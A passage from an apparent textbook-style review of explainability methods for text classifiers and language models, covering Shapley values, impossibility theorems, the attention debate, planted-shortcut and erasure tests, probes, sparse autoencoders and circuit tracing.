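In both models, the Shapley values are −2.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". Integrated Gradients gives the same scores with the empty baseline and the simplest formula for model A. But deleting "good" from "not good" raises model A's rating from −2 to −1 and lowers model B's from −2 to −2.5. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether the deletion will raise or lower the rating.

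Write a for the rating of "not" alone, b for "good" alone and c for the whole phrase, with the empty text at 0. The Shapley values are then:

- "not": ½ (a + c − b)
- "good": ½ (b + c − a)

These scores depend only on c and b − a. Any model with c = −2 and b − a = 3 therefore gets the scores −2.5 and +0.5, whether its rating for "not" alone is −1, −2.5 or +100. Deleting "good" leaves "not", so the scores put no limit on how the deletion can change the rating.

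A word can also score zero and still affect the rating. If model A rated "good" alone at +1 instead of +2, the word would score ½ (1 − 2 + 1) = 0, even though it would raise the rating by 1 when it stands alone and lower it by 1 after "not".

### No guarantee of beating a coin toss

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for every scoring method with two properties:

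- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Deletion does not, because its scores for "not good" add up to −5 instead of −2, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

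The theorem treats reading a score as a statistical test. A user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature changes a little, and has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The user sees the scores and decides whether to reject the first hypothesis, using a rule that may be partly random. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the rule rejects it when the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate each probability for the least favourable model that fits the relevant hypothesis, because a guarantee has to hold for every such model.

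A user who ignores the scores and rejects the first hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Any such guesser's two figures add up to 1, while a rule that was right 90% of the time in both cases would reach 1.8. The theorem is that every rule based on complete and linear scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule can guarantee a total above 1. This requires a rich class of models, able to follow either hypothesis near the input and then bend in straight pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify. The baseline must also include inputs outside the small region that the user is asking about.

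The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but have the same score. Suppose there is one feature, with value 1 and baseline 0. The first model is f(x) = x. The second is f(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5 and f(x) = 2 − x after that. Both give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires both scores to be 1, but at the input the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling. Linearity extends the argument to many features, since the two models can ignore all the others. A rule that uses only scores must therefore reject a hypothesis about the model's behavior near the input with the same probability for both models, say 0.3, so it can do no better than guessing at telling them apart.

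Conversely, changing a model's behaviour near the baseline can produce any score without changing its behaviour near the input. This is why Bilodeau and colleagues object to a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

The plain gradient does better on one narrow task. It always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

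### How far the theorem reaches

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average case, using simple curves of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. Even for these simple models, with a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 at least 25% but less than 50% of the time.

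In their experiments, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the scores showed if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. These were ordinary trained networks, so the failure isn't confined to specially built examples, though none of the datasets was text.

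Text also doesn't fit the theorem's assumption that features vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof carries over to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word that is either present or deleted has only two. If a text has just one such word, completeness makes its score equal to the effect of deleting it. With two or more words, interactions can make the scores differ from the effects of deletion, as models A and B show. The closer a language model is to adding up separate contributions from each word, the closer Shapley values come to those effects. ProxySPEX improved its results by including interactions, which suggests that large models are often not close to additive.

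Replacing a word differs from deleting it because any of thousands of tokens could take its place, and SHAP's average over those tokens doesn't determine the effect of any particular one.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider range of methods. Its test assumes a user who knows the model's class and its output for one input. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the user previously had to consider possible. Gradients fail this test for differentiable functions in general, because a tiny change in the function near the input can give the gradient any value. SHAP fails it for decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions, if the series can be any length. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, as long as their number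 is finite.

Gradients and SHAP both become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough. For gradients, this means that the slope can't change too quickly, and for SHAP on trees, it means that the number of questions is limited. A counterfactual explanation, which is an edit that flips the model's decision, is informative for any model if it is provably the smallest such edit, because every smaller edit must then leave the decision unchanged. Without that proof, an edit found by a search is uninformative for complex models. Search programs used in practice rarely provide the proof.

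This is a demanding standard. SHAP fails it even for models that add up one unlimited tree per feature, although it recovers each tree's contribution exactly. An explanation must also rule out a pattern with certainty, not just make it unlikely. Günther and colleagues leave weaker, probabilistic guarantees, text and large language models to later work. They accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. The LIME scores that exposed the newsgroup classifier were useful in this way.

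Researchers also disagree about what Shapley values are supposed to measure. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports classifiers in which a feature that matters to a prediction has an exact Shapley value of zero, while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. Here "irrelevant" must mean irrelevant to that particular prediction, because a feature that never changes any output always gets zero. Defenders can reply that Shapley values measure a different kind of importance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that it is hard to see what the values could mean without misleading decision-makers. It adds that advocates had justified the method by promising that any feature with no influence on the prediction would get zero.

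Defenders of Shapley values are right that each value has an exact meaning. It is a word's average effect on the model's output over all the orders in which the words could be added. But hardly anyone who asks why a model rated a review as negative wants to know that average.

### Rankings across retrained models

So far the model has stayed fixed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what happens to a ranking of features when someone trains the model again. They want the ranking to be:

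- **Faithful:** if one feature has a higher importance score than another in a model, it ranks higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

"Complete" here does not mean that the scores add up to a total, as it does in the earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, so the two theorems are easy to confuse. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that having both completeness and linearity gives no guarantee about the model's behaviour near an input. Caraker and colleagues describe this result as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

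Two of the equally accurate film classifiers show why no ranking can have all three properties. The first puts its whole weight on "boring" and the second on "dull". A complete ranking must place one word first, say "boring". Stability then requires the same order for both classifiers, but faithfulness to the second requires "dull" to come first. If the ranking starts with "dull" instead, stability conflicts with faithfulness to the first classifier.

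The proof needs only two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues checked it and about 300 other results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The checking was less useful for this short proof than for the longer calculations, where it exposed two contradictions in their original assumptions.

Caraker and colleagues measured how often such pairs of models occur in practice by training 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair of features changed places in the importance ranking in more than 10% of the models. In a breast-cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Correlation alone wasn't enough to make rankings unstable. A set of loan records contained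 a pair with a correlation of 0.86 but had no unstable rankings, because one feature in each correlated pair was clearly more important than the other.

There is less evidence for text. With 50 tree-based models trained on word frequencies in newsgroup posts, the top-ranked word was unstable for 60% of the documents, though only two pairs of words flipped their order of importance in more than 10% of cases. Caraker and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small transformer, five times on film reviews. Of the neighbouring token pairs, 14.5% flipped in more than 10% of cases, and "not" and "bad" flipped in 40%. They call this preliminary, partly because they ranked the tokens by attention, which is not the kind of score their theory describes. The sample was also very small, with five models and 59 pairs of tokens.

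The result still allows people to explain a single fixed model. If the ranking doesn't have to be stable, it can be faithful to that model and order all its features, except where scores are exactly tied. The result matters when people treat the ranking as a fact about the world or expect it to stay the same after retraining. In a simulation of loan decisions with 25 models, the main reason given to 43.2% of rejected applicants would have depended on which model the lender used. Even if each reason was true of its own model, it could be of little use to an applicant deciding what to change.

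Caraker and colleagues propose averaging importance scores over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie between two features when neither scores consistently higher. This makes the ranking more stable but less complete. The method is practical for small models, but training a large language model 25 times is far too expensive. The average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, while a person affected by a decision usually wants to know about the model that made it.

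### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that show it. For example, a user who wants to know what happens to "not good" without "good" can run the model on "not". Model A outputs −1 and model B outputs −2.5, so the user doesn't have to infer the answer from word scores.

They prove how well this works for detecting whether a model uses a feature that it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Suppose that the output never changes faster than L times the change in the input. The user wants to detect an effect of size ε when the feature moves by up to δ, so the program runs the model at n random points in that range and raises an alarm only if it sees such an effect. It then never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

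1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity of about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs.

To answer a question about deleting words, a program can test every case instead of random points. For a 40-word review, testing every single deletion takes 40 runs and testing every pair takes 780, but testing every possible combination takes about a trillion. Direct querying is therefore practical for a narrow question but impractical for explaining why the model produced its output, which is what word scores seem to explain. It also requires access to the model, and the shortened texts may be unlike anything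 in its training data.

In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) describes a gap between the technical problems that explanation methods address and the real tasks people want them for. In each of her three case studies, on images, text and graphs, researchers introduced a method without guarantees for any real task, and later evaluations of it produced conflicting results. She concludes that none of these methods explains models reliably for every purpose.

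Scores can come with guarantees when the task is specific enough. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, study the common practice of averaging the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and dropping the feature if the average is small. They first show that this practice can fail, using a counterexample in which a feature's SHAP value is zero for every input that can occur, yet the output clearly depends on the feature. This can happen because SHAP also uses the model's outputs for combinations of values that never occur, and those outputs can cancel the feature's real effect.

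Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the scores, so that the average covers those combinations too. A small average then guarantees that dropping the feature makes little difference, even for the usual approximation to SHAP. For a classifier that counts words, shuffling would create mixtures of words that nobody has written, so the guarantee depends on the kind of unnatural input that other researchers try to avoid. It also covers a feature's role across a whole dataset, not its effect in one text.

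Exact Shapley values also provide some guarantee for comparisons between models. Sarpong and Commey note that these values are consistent, which means that if a word contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other words are present, its score in the first model is at least as high. Approximations based on a limited number of samples can break this rule.

Other guarantees concern stability. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that SHAP scores can be stable under small changes to the input if the model is smooth and the averages that stand in for missing features also change smoothly. These conditions suit measurements such as temperature better than text, where one word can't change gradually into another. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) offer a certificate that works with any model and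 any scoring method, which they tested on both language and images. It estimates how often the model's prediction stays the same when further features are added to those the scores picked out. A high estimate means that the selected words are enough to keep the prediction the same in most of these trials, but it doesn't show that the model gave each word the weight its score suggests.

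## Tests of word scores where the right answer is known

A proof about a scoring method covers a whole class of models, including many that nobody would train. To learn how well the method works on an ordinary text classifier, researchers must run it on one and compare the scores with the words that determined the output, but usually nobody knows which words those were. The best-known dispute in the field, over attention, began when researchers compared one uncertain ranking of words with another.

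### The dispute over attention

In the late 2010s, many text classifiers were LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and update a running summary. A single attention layer then combined the activations at all positions into one weighted sum. Researchers often published a text with its most heavily weighted words highlighted, as if those words had produced the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that reading on tasks that included classifying film reviews, news and hospital records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the ranking of words by attention share with rankings of the same words by gradient and by deletion. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the proportion of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. On sentences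 from film reviews, tau between attention and gradients averaged about 0.4, which means the rankings agreed on about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, tau was only about 0.1.

The match was much better, with averages from about 0.5 to 0.8, in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspect the LSTM's running summary causes the weaker match in the LSTM. By the time the network applies attention, the activation at "waste" also contains information about neighbouring words, so a large share of attention at that position needn't mean the word itself mattered.

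They also altered the attention shares without changing the rest of the network. In one negative film review, "waste" had a large share and the network gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Randomly shuffling the shares changed that output by a median of 0.006. A deliberate search then found a very different set of shares, with "was" on top, that still produced 0.01. Every dataset contained many such texts. The main exception was the hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words almost determine the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the output.

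Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the altered shares. A trained network computes its shares with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had set the shares by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests.

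One test fixed all the shares at the same value to see whether the classifier needed attention. On the diabetes records, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On one set of news articles, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news tasks from the argument, since attention can hardly explain a decision that doesn't depend on it. Another test trained the same network from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the shares varied widely across these runs, so the altered shares found for those patients are less remarkable.

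In the remaining tests, they first used the LSTM's shares to guide a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes records this network scored 0.753, against 0.699 when it learned its own shares and 0.404 with equal shares. They also trained a rival LSTM to copy the original's outputs while attending to different words. On full-length film reviews the rival matched the original's F1 score, although its attention differed by an average of 0.41 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. But when shares from a rival trained this way guided the simple network, it scored only 0.700 on those reviews, against 0.905 with the original LSTM's shares.

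The guiding test shows that attention picks out words that help to predict the label. This is a property of the texts, and the LSTM may not have relied on those words. The rival is more direct evidence about faithfulness, because it shows that a trained network can give nearly the same outputs with quite different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that this should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation of a model's decision.

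So the two sides agreed that attention in these classifiers is not arbitrary, but that it does not single out the words responsible for an output either. They still disagreed about what "explanation" means. If an explanation only has to be plausible, a second one doesn't refute the first, and the way to judge either is to ask people. If it has to identify the words responsible, as Jain and Wallace assumed, the existence of very different alternatives is strong evidence against it.

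Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the dispute over attention had missed an easier answer, which was to use gradients, Integrated Gradients or deletion. Most of the participants wanted to tell a model's developers which input words mattered most, and these methods exist for that purpose. They follow the computation from the words to the output, whereas attention describes one point along the way. Computing a gradient takes one line of code. Critics had also judged attention by its agreement with gradients, so a developer might as well use the gradients. The argument is persuasive about attention, but it doesn't show that the alternatives work, and Bastings and Filippova endorse none of them in particular.

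### Methods that disagree with one another

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, measured how well the alternatives agree with one another. They applied LIME, Integrated Gradients, two versions of SHAP and a related method called DeepLIFT to 500 texts from each of five datasets. Across pairs of methods that were not closely related, tau averaged 0.43 for an LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. On film-review sentences, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave nearly the same ranking for the LSTM (0.87) but almost unrelated rankings for the transformer (0.05). The established methods would therefore also fail a test that judged new methods by their agreement with established ones.

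Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between methods does not measure their quality, and *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) argues the same for attention in particular. Part of the reason is that Kendall's tau counts every pair of words. If only three words in a review matter, two methods can agree on those three and still order the other forty differently, which lowers tau.

Comparing only the top-ranked words removes that problem, but the methods still disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on an LSTM that sorted news by topic, using the 11 highest-scoring words in texts that averaged about 44 words. For most pairs of methods, the two lists had the same word in the same place less than 10% of the time, compared with about 2% for random lists. Plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input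 shared 61% of their top words in any order, compared with 25% by chance. Methods also disagree on tasks other than classification. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports average rank correlations between 0.17 and 0.44 for several pairs of methods on news summaries.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a separate online study, 86% of responses described either an arbitrary way of choosing between them, such as sticking to a favourite method, or no way at all.

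Someone choosing between two methods for a practical job, such as finding out what a classifier has wrongly learned, needs to test them on a case where the right answer is already known. Comparing their scores with each other isn't enough, because two methods can agree and still be wrong, or disagree only because they correctly measure different things, as deletion and Shapley values do for "not good".

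### Planted shortcuts

One way to know which words a classifier relies on is to train it to rely on words you choose. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to rely on shortcuts, which are simple rules that predict the label in the training data but would fail elsewhere. Ordinary classifiers learn such rules by accident. For example, earlier researchers had found that BERT classifiers largely ignore the text of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

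The researchers planted a shortcut by inserting two invented tokens, "#0" and "#1", at random places in a randomly chosen review. They labelled the review negative if "#0" came first and positive if "#1" came first, whatever the reviewer had written. These altered reviews enlarged the training data by 20%. They also put one of the tokens into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so that neither token predicted anything alone. In an easier version, a single token decided the label. In a third version, the token decided the label only when another special token was also present.

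Two checks confirmed that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. On new texts labelled by the shortcut, they were right at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Bastings and colleagues then counted how many of the planted tokens each method ranked first, or in the first two places when the tokens were planted as a pair. The table gives the percentages as ranges over three datasets: film-review sentences, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. With random scores, at most 10% of the planted tokens ranked this high for the LSTM.

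| Method and setting | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 37–100 | 50–56 | 99 | 87–100 |
| Gradient, average | 25–59 | 20–60 | 41 | 38–45 |
| Gradient × input | 100 | 35–92 | 29–59 | 31–58 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 99–100 | 67–95 | 29–59 | 31–58 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 100 | 71–87 | 69–99 | 47–71 |
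| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 100 | 66–85 | 98–100 | 59–88 |

The first two rows differ only in how the developer reduces a token's gradient to a single score. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each number in the token's embedding, and the score can be the list's length as a vector or its average. For (3, −3), the length is about 4.2, but the average is 0 because averaging lets large effects cancel. On BERT, averaging cut the method's success by more than half. Bastings and colleagues think this also explains why another team, which used averaged scores, found single planted tokens only 12–13% of the time.

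The baseline also matters. Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended the zero embedding for text. On film-review sentences, Integrated Gradients found 29% of the single tokens planted in BERT's data with that baseline and 71% with BERT's mask token. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

No method was best in every test. The length of the gradient was almost perfect for BERT but found only about half the tokens in the LSTM's two-token shortcuts, the score a method would get by always finding one token and missing the other. In full reviews with an ordered pair, a developer would have to read about 50 words down the LSTM's ranking to find both tokens, but only two words down BERT's. Gradient × input did far better on the LSTM than on BERT. Even on the LSTM, its result in full reviews fell from 100% for one token to 35% when the token needed another beside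 it.

These results are clear, but they cover a narrow problem. Each figure comes from one trained copy of a model, on English texts with two possible labels. The invented tokens never occur in the original data, so the right answer is unambiguous, but this may make the shortcut easier to spot than "3 out of 10", whose words are common.

### Erasing the highlighted words

Planting a shortcut means training a new model. To test explanations of a model that already exists, researchers more often delete the highlighted words and see what happens to the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, use two such measures:

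comprehensiveness = P(label | full text) − P(label | text without the selected words)

sufficiency = P(label | full text) − P(label | selected words alone)

A good selection has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words lowers the model's confidence, and low sufficiency, because the words alone nearly preserve the output. The film classifier gives "Excellent but boring" a 62% probability of being negative. Without "boring" the probability is 18%, so selecting "boring" has a comprehensiveness of 0.44. With "boring" alone the probability is 85%, so sufficiency is about −0.2, which is negative because the classifier is more confident without "excellent". Selecting "but" has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.20, which correctly marks it as a poor choice.

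For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.19 for LIME, 0.14 for gradients, 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random scores. Attention's selections were more plausible than LIME's, in that they agreed more closely with the passages people had marked, although they were less faithful by this measure. On a fact-checking task, deleting the words with the most attention had hardly more effect than deleting random words (0.037 against 0.034).

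LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on five of the seven datasets by a clear margin, but it has an advantage in this test because both LIME and the test use the model's outputs on texts with missing words. On BERT's planted shortcuts, the length of the gradient did as well as LIME or better in eight of the nine comparisons.

The altered texts are also unlike anything in the training data, an objection that Bastings and Filippova raise against erasure tests in particular. Hase and colleagues are right that the deletion still caused the drop in that model, but this doesn't make the comparison between methods fair, because a method could score highly by selecting words whose removal garbles the sentence.

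*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes two conditions in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a specified kind of change to the input. That kind of change must also be valid, which for masking means that the model was trained on masked texts. Gradients fail the first condition because the effect of a tiny change need not match the effect of removing a word, and deletion methods fail the second on most models.

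Retraining the model on texts with the selected words removed would make such texts similar to its training data. Neely and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind in which gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings. Retraining also produces a different model from the one to be explained.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran each scoring method on a trained image classifier and then on the same network with random weights. This model parameter randomization test needs no planted rule or deleted word. The network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method gives both networks the same scores, those scores can't reflect what the trained network learned.

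The weights were randomised one layer at a time, starting from the output. Plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same picture however many layers were randomised. Its pictures resembled those of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using any model. With Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost at once. Anyone judging by eye would have missed this change, because a bird's outline stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation.

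The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies the collected gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, and in an image that difference is a picture of the bird. Text has no such outline, and Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the check on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. The median similarity between the scores before and after randomisation was close to zero, with or without the multiplication. They illustrate the result with only a handful of sentences, but it suggests that the failure on images doesn't occur on text.

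The check shows only that scores depend on the weights, so any arbitrary calculation on the weights would pass it. Integrated Gradients passed on BERT, yet with a zero baseline it missed 71% of the single tokens planted in the same collection of sentences.

Failing a sanity check is also less conclusive than it seems, because the result can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changed the task so that each image contained more than one object but only one determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation then passed. Chaszczewicz infers that a failure applies only to the combination of method, network and task that was tested. In some combinations, the network's structure alone can produce highlights that look like an explanation, even without training.

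### Tests on large language models

LSTMs and BERT are old models and only chose between labels in these tests. A large language model writes whole passages, so an erasure test has to measure how the passage changes. Facts the model remembers from training can hide the effect of a deletion. Suppose a model writes a short biography from a page of notes, and the test deletes the sentence with the birth date. If the model learned the date in training, it may still write the same biography. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that such remembered facts limited comprehensiveness for every method it tested on biographies. A low score can therefore mean that the method chose the wrong sentence, or that it chose the right one but the model didn't need it.

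The scoring formula can also favour one method over another for irrelevant reasons. Some recent tests use soft erasure, which keeps more of a token the higher its score, instead of deleting the top tokens. A method whose scores average 0.8 therefore keeps much more of the text than one whose scores average 0.2, and the output changes less whether or not the method picked the right tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects this by making every method retain the same amount. Under this correction, some methods find a few tokens that are enough to preserve the output, some find broad evidence whose removal damages it, and some give high scores to nearly everything. The top-ranked method depends on which of these behaviours the test rewards.

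Walker and Ewetz used erasure to test their way of tracing influence through a model's intermediate text. On two question-answering datasets, adding the tracing to five existing scoring methods improved the result in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The average gain on mathematics problems was 16%. These results consistently support the tracing, but the models had at most 8 billion parameters. Comparing each method with its own improved version also doesn't show which method is best to start from.

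Results from changes inside a model are weaker. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features of a language model instead of words, then altered each feature to measure its effect on the output. Scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effect and roughly zero with its direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier trained on the same features had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction. The SHAP scores would therefore give a user some idea of which features mattered, but almost none of whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output.

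None of these tests on large models uses a planted shortcut, so they can't show whether the length of the gradient is still the best way to find one. There is little reason to assume that the older rankings apply to large models. The ranking of methods already changed between the LSTM and BERT, on the same data with the same shortcuts, and recent papers on large models disagree about how well Integrated Gradients works.

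### What a passed test allows

A developer with a BERT classifier can reasonably use the length of the gradient to look for a word or pair of words that decides the label, but the evidence supports little beyond that. In the ordered-pair experiment, the method ranked "#0" and "#1" highest almost every time, but the highlights would look the same if the two tokens mattered regardless of order, or if each mattered by itself. To discover the rule, the developer has to swap the tokens and run the classifier again. The score also doesn't show which label a word favours, because a length can't be negative.

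A ranking with nothing suspicious at the top is weak evidence that a classifier is sound. Some shortcuts, such as overlap between two sentences or the position of a phrase, don't belong to any particular word. Bastings and colleagues left these out of their tests because highlighting would hardly help a person see them. They also say that word scores don't show a model's logic or how its inputs interact.

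Their procedure is probably more useful than their ranking of methods. A developer who suspects that a toxicity classifier reacts to certain names can plant a similar pattern in a copy of the training data, train a second classifier on it, and see which method and settings recover the pattern. The developer can then apply that method with those settings to the original classifier and test any name it highlights by replacing it with another.

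## Evidence from inside the network

Replacing a name and running a classifier again shows whether the name affects the output, but not how the network processed the name in between. To find that out, researchers study the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Anyone with the network's weights can record all of these numbers, and can also change one and let the computation continue.

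The main methods support claims of different strength. A probe can show that an activation contains some information. A sparse autoencoder can show that a few nameable features can approximately reconstruct an activation. Only an intervention can show that the output depends on a particular part of the network.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as its sentiment or a word's part of speech, from activations. Many probes are logistic regressions like the film classifier, but they take the numbers in an activation as input instead of word counts.

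To look for sentiment at layer 8, a researcher runs labelled reviews through the network, records the activations at that layer and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on reviews that weren't used to train it.

High accuracy means that the activation contains enough information to work out the sentiment, but the probe may be working it out rather than the network. Suppose layer 8 only recorded which words a review contained. A probe could learn a positive weight for "excellent" and a negative one for "boring" and do as well as the film classifier, even though the network had never distinguished praise from complaint. Even if the network does compute sentiment, it may not use it for the output in question.

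### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only properties that someone has thought to label. Researchers can instead look at neurons, the individual numbers computed inside a feed-forward network, and see which inputs make each one large. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The most famous example, a neuron in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

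The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several things was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of neuron activations. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several things without superposition, for example when the features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons.

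A network can store three features in two numbers by giving them the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, it multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. If only B is active, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87), which gives about 1 for B and −0.5 for each of the others. Replacing negative results with zero then leaves only B. But if all three features are active, their directions add up to (0, 0), the same activation as when none are active. The scheme therefore works only when few features are active at once.

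A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. For an activation h, it computes

f = ReLU(Wh + b)
ĥ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f is a list of feature strengths, usually much longer than h, and ĥ is the reconstructed activation. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make this total as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. In the example, a successful autoencoder would turn (−0.5, 0.87) back into roughly "B is 1, A and C are 0". A person or another model then reads the texts on which each feature is strongest and names the feature. The name is a guess based on those examples, and it may not fit texts on which the feature is weaker.

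It is also hard to tell how good an autoencoder is. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on the method and tracked the reconstruction error. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, calls this tracking a tactical error because nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be. The team learned more by using the features for particular tasks. It had expected classifiers built on the features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders did lead researchers to things they weren't looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about the person or thing in the text.

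In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same team's work, Nanda recommends autoencoders for suggesting hypotheses but says simpler methods work better when a researcher already knows which concept to detect or change. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a similar result on the AxBench benchmark, where autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

### Interventions and circuit tracing

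An intervention changes an activation while the network is running. Ablation sets a part's output to zero or to its average, patching copies in an activation from a different text, and steering adds or subtracts a direction. If the network's output changes, it depended on what the researcher altered, at least for the text being tested.

Circuit tracing combines sparse features with interventions to find a circuit, a set of parts that together produce a behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 version, sparse features replace the network's feed-forward steps. For a given prompt, a program calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and drops the weak connections. Researchers simplify the resulting graph by hand, then check it by changing the same features in the original model.

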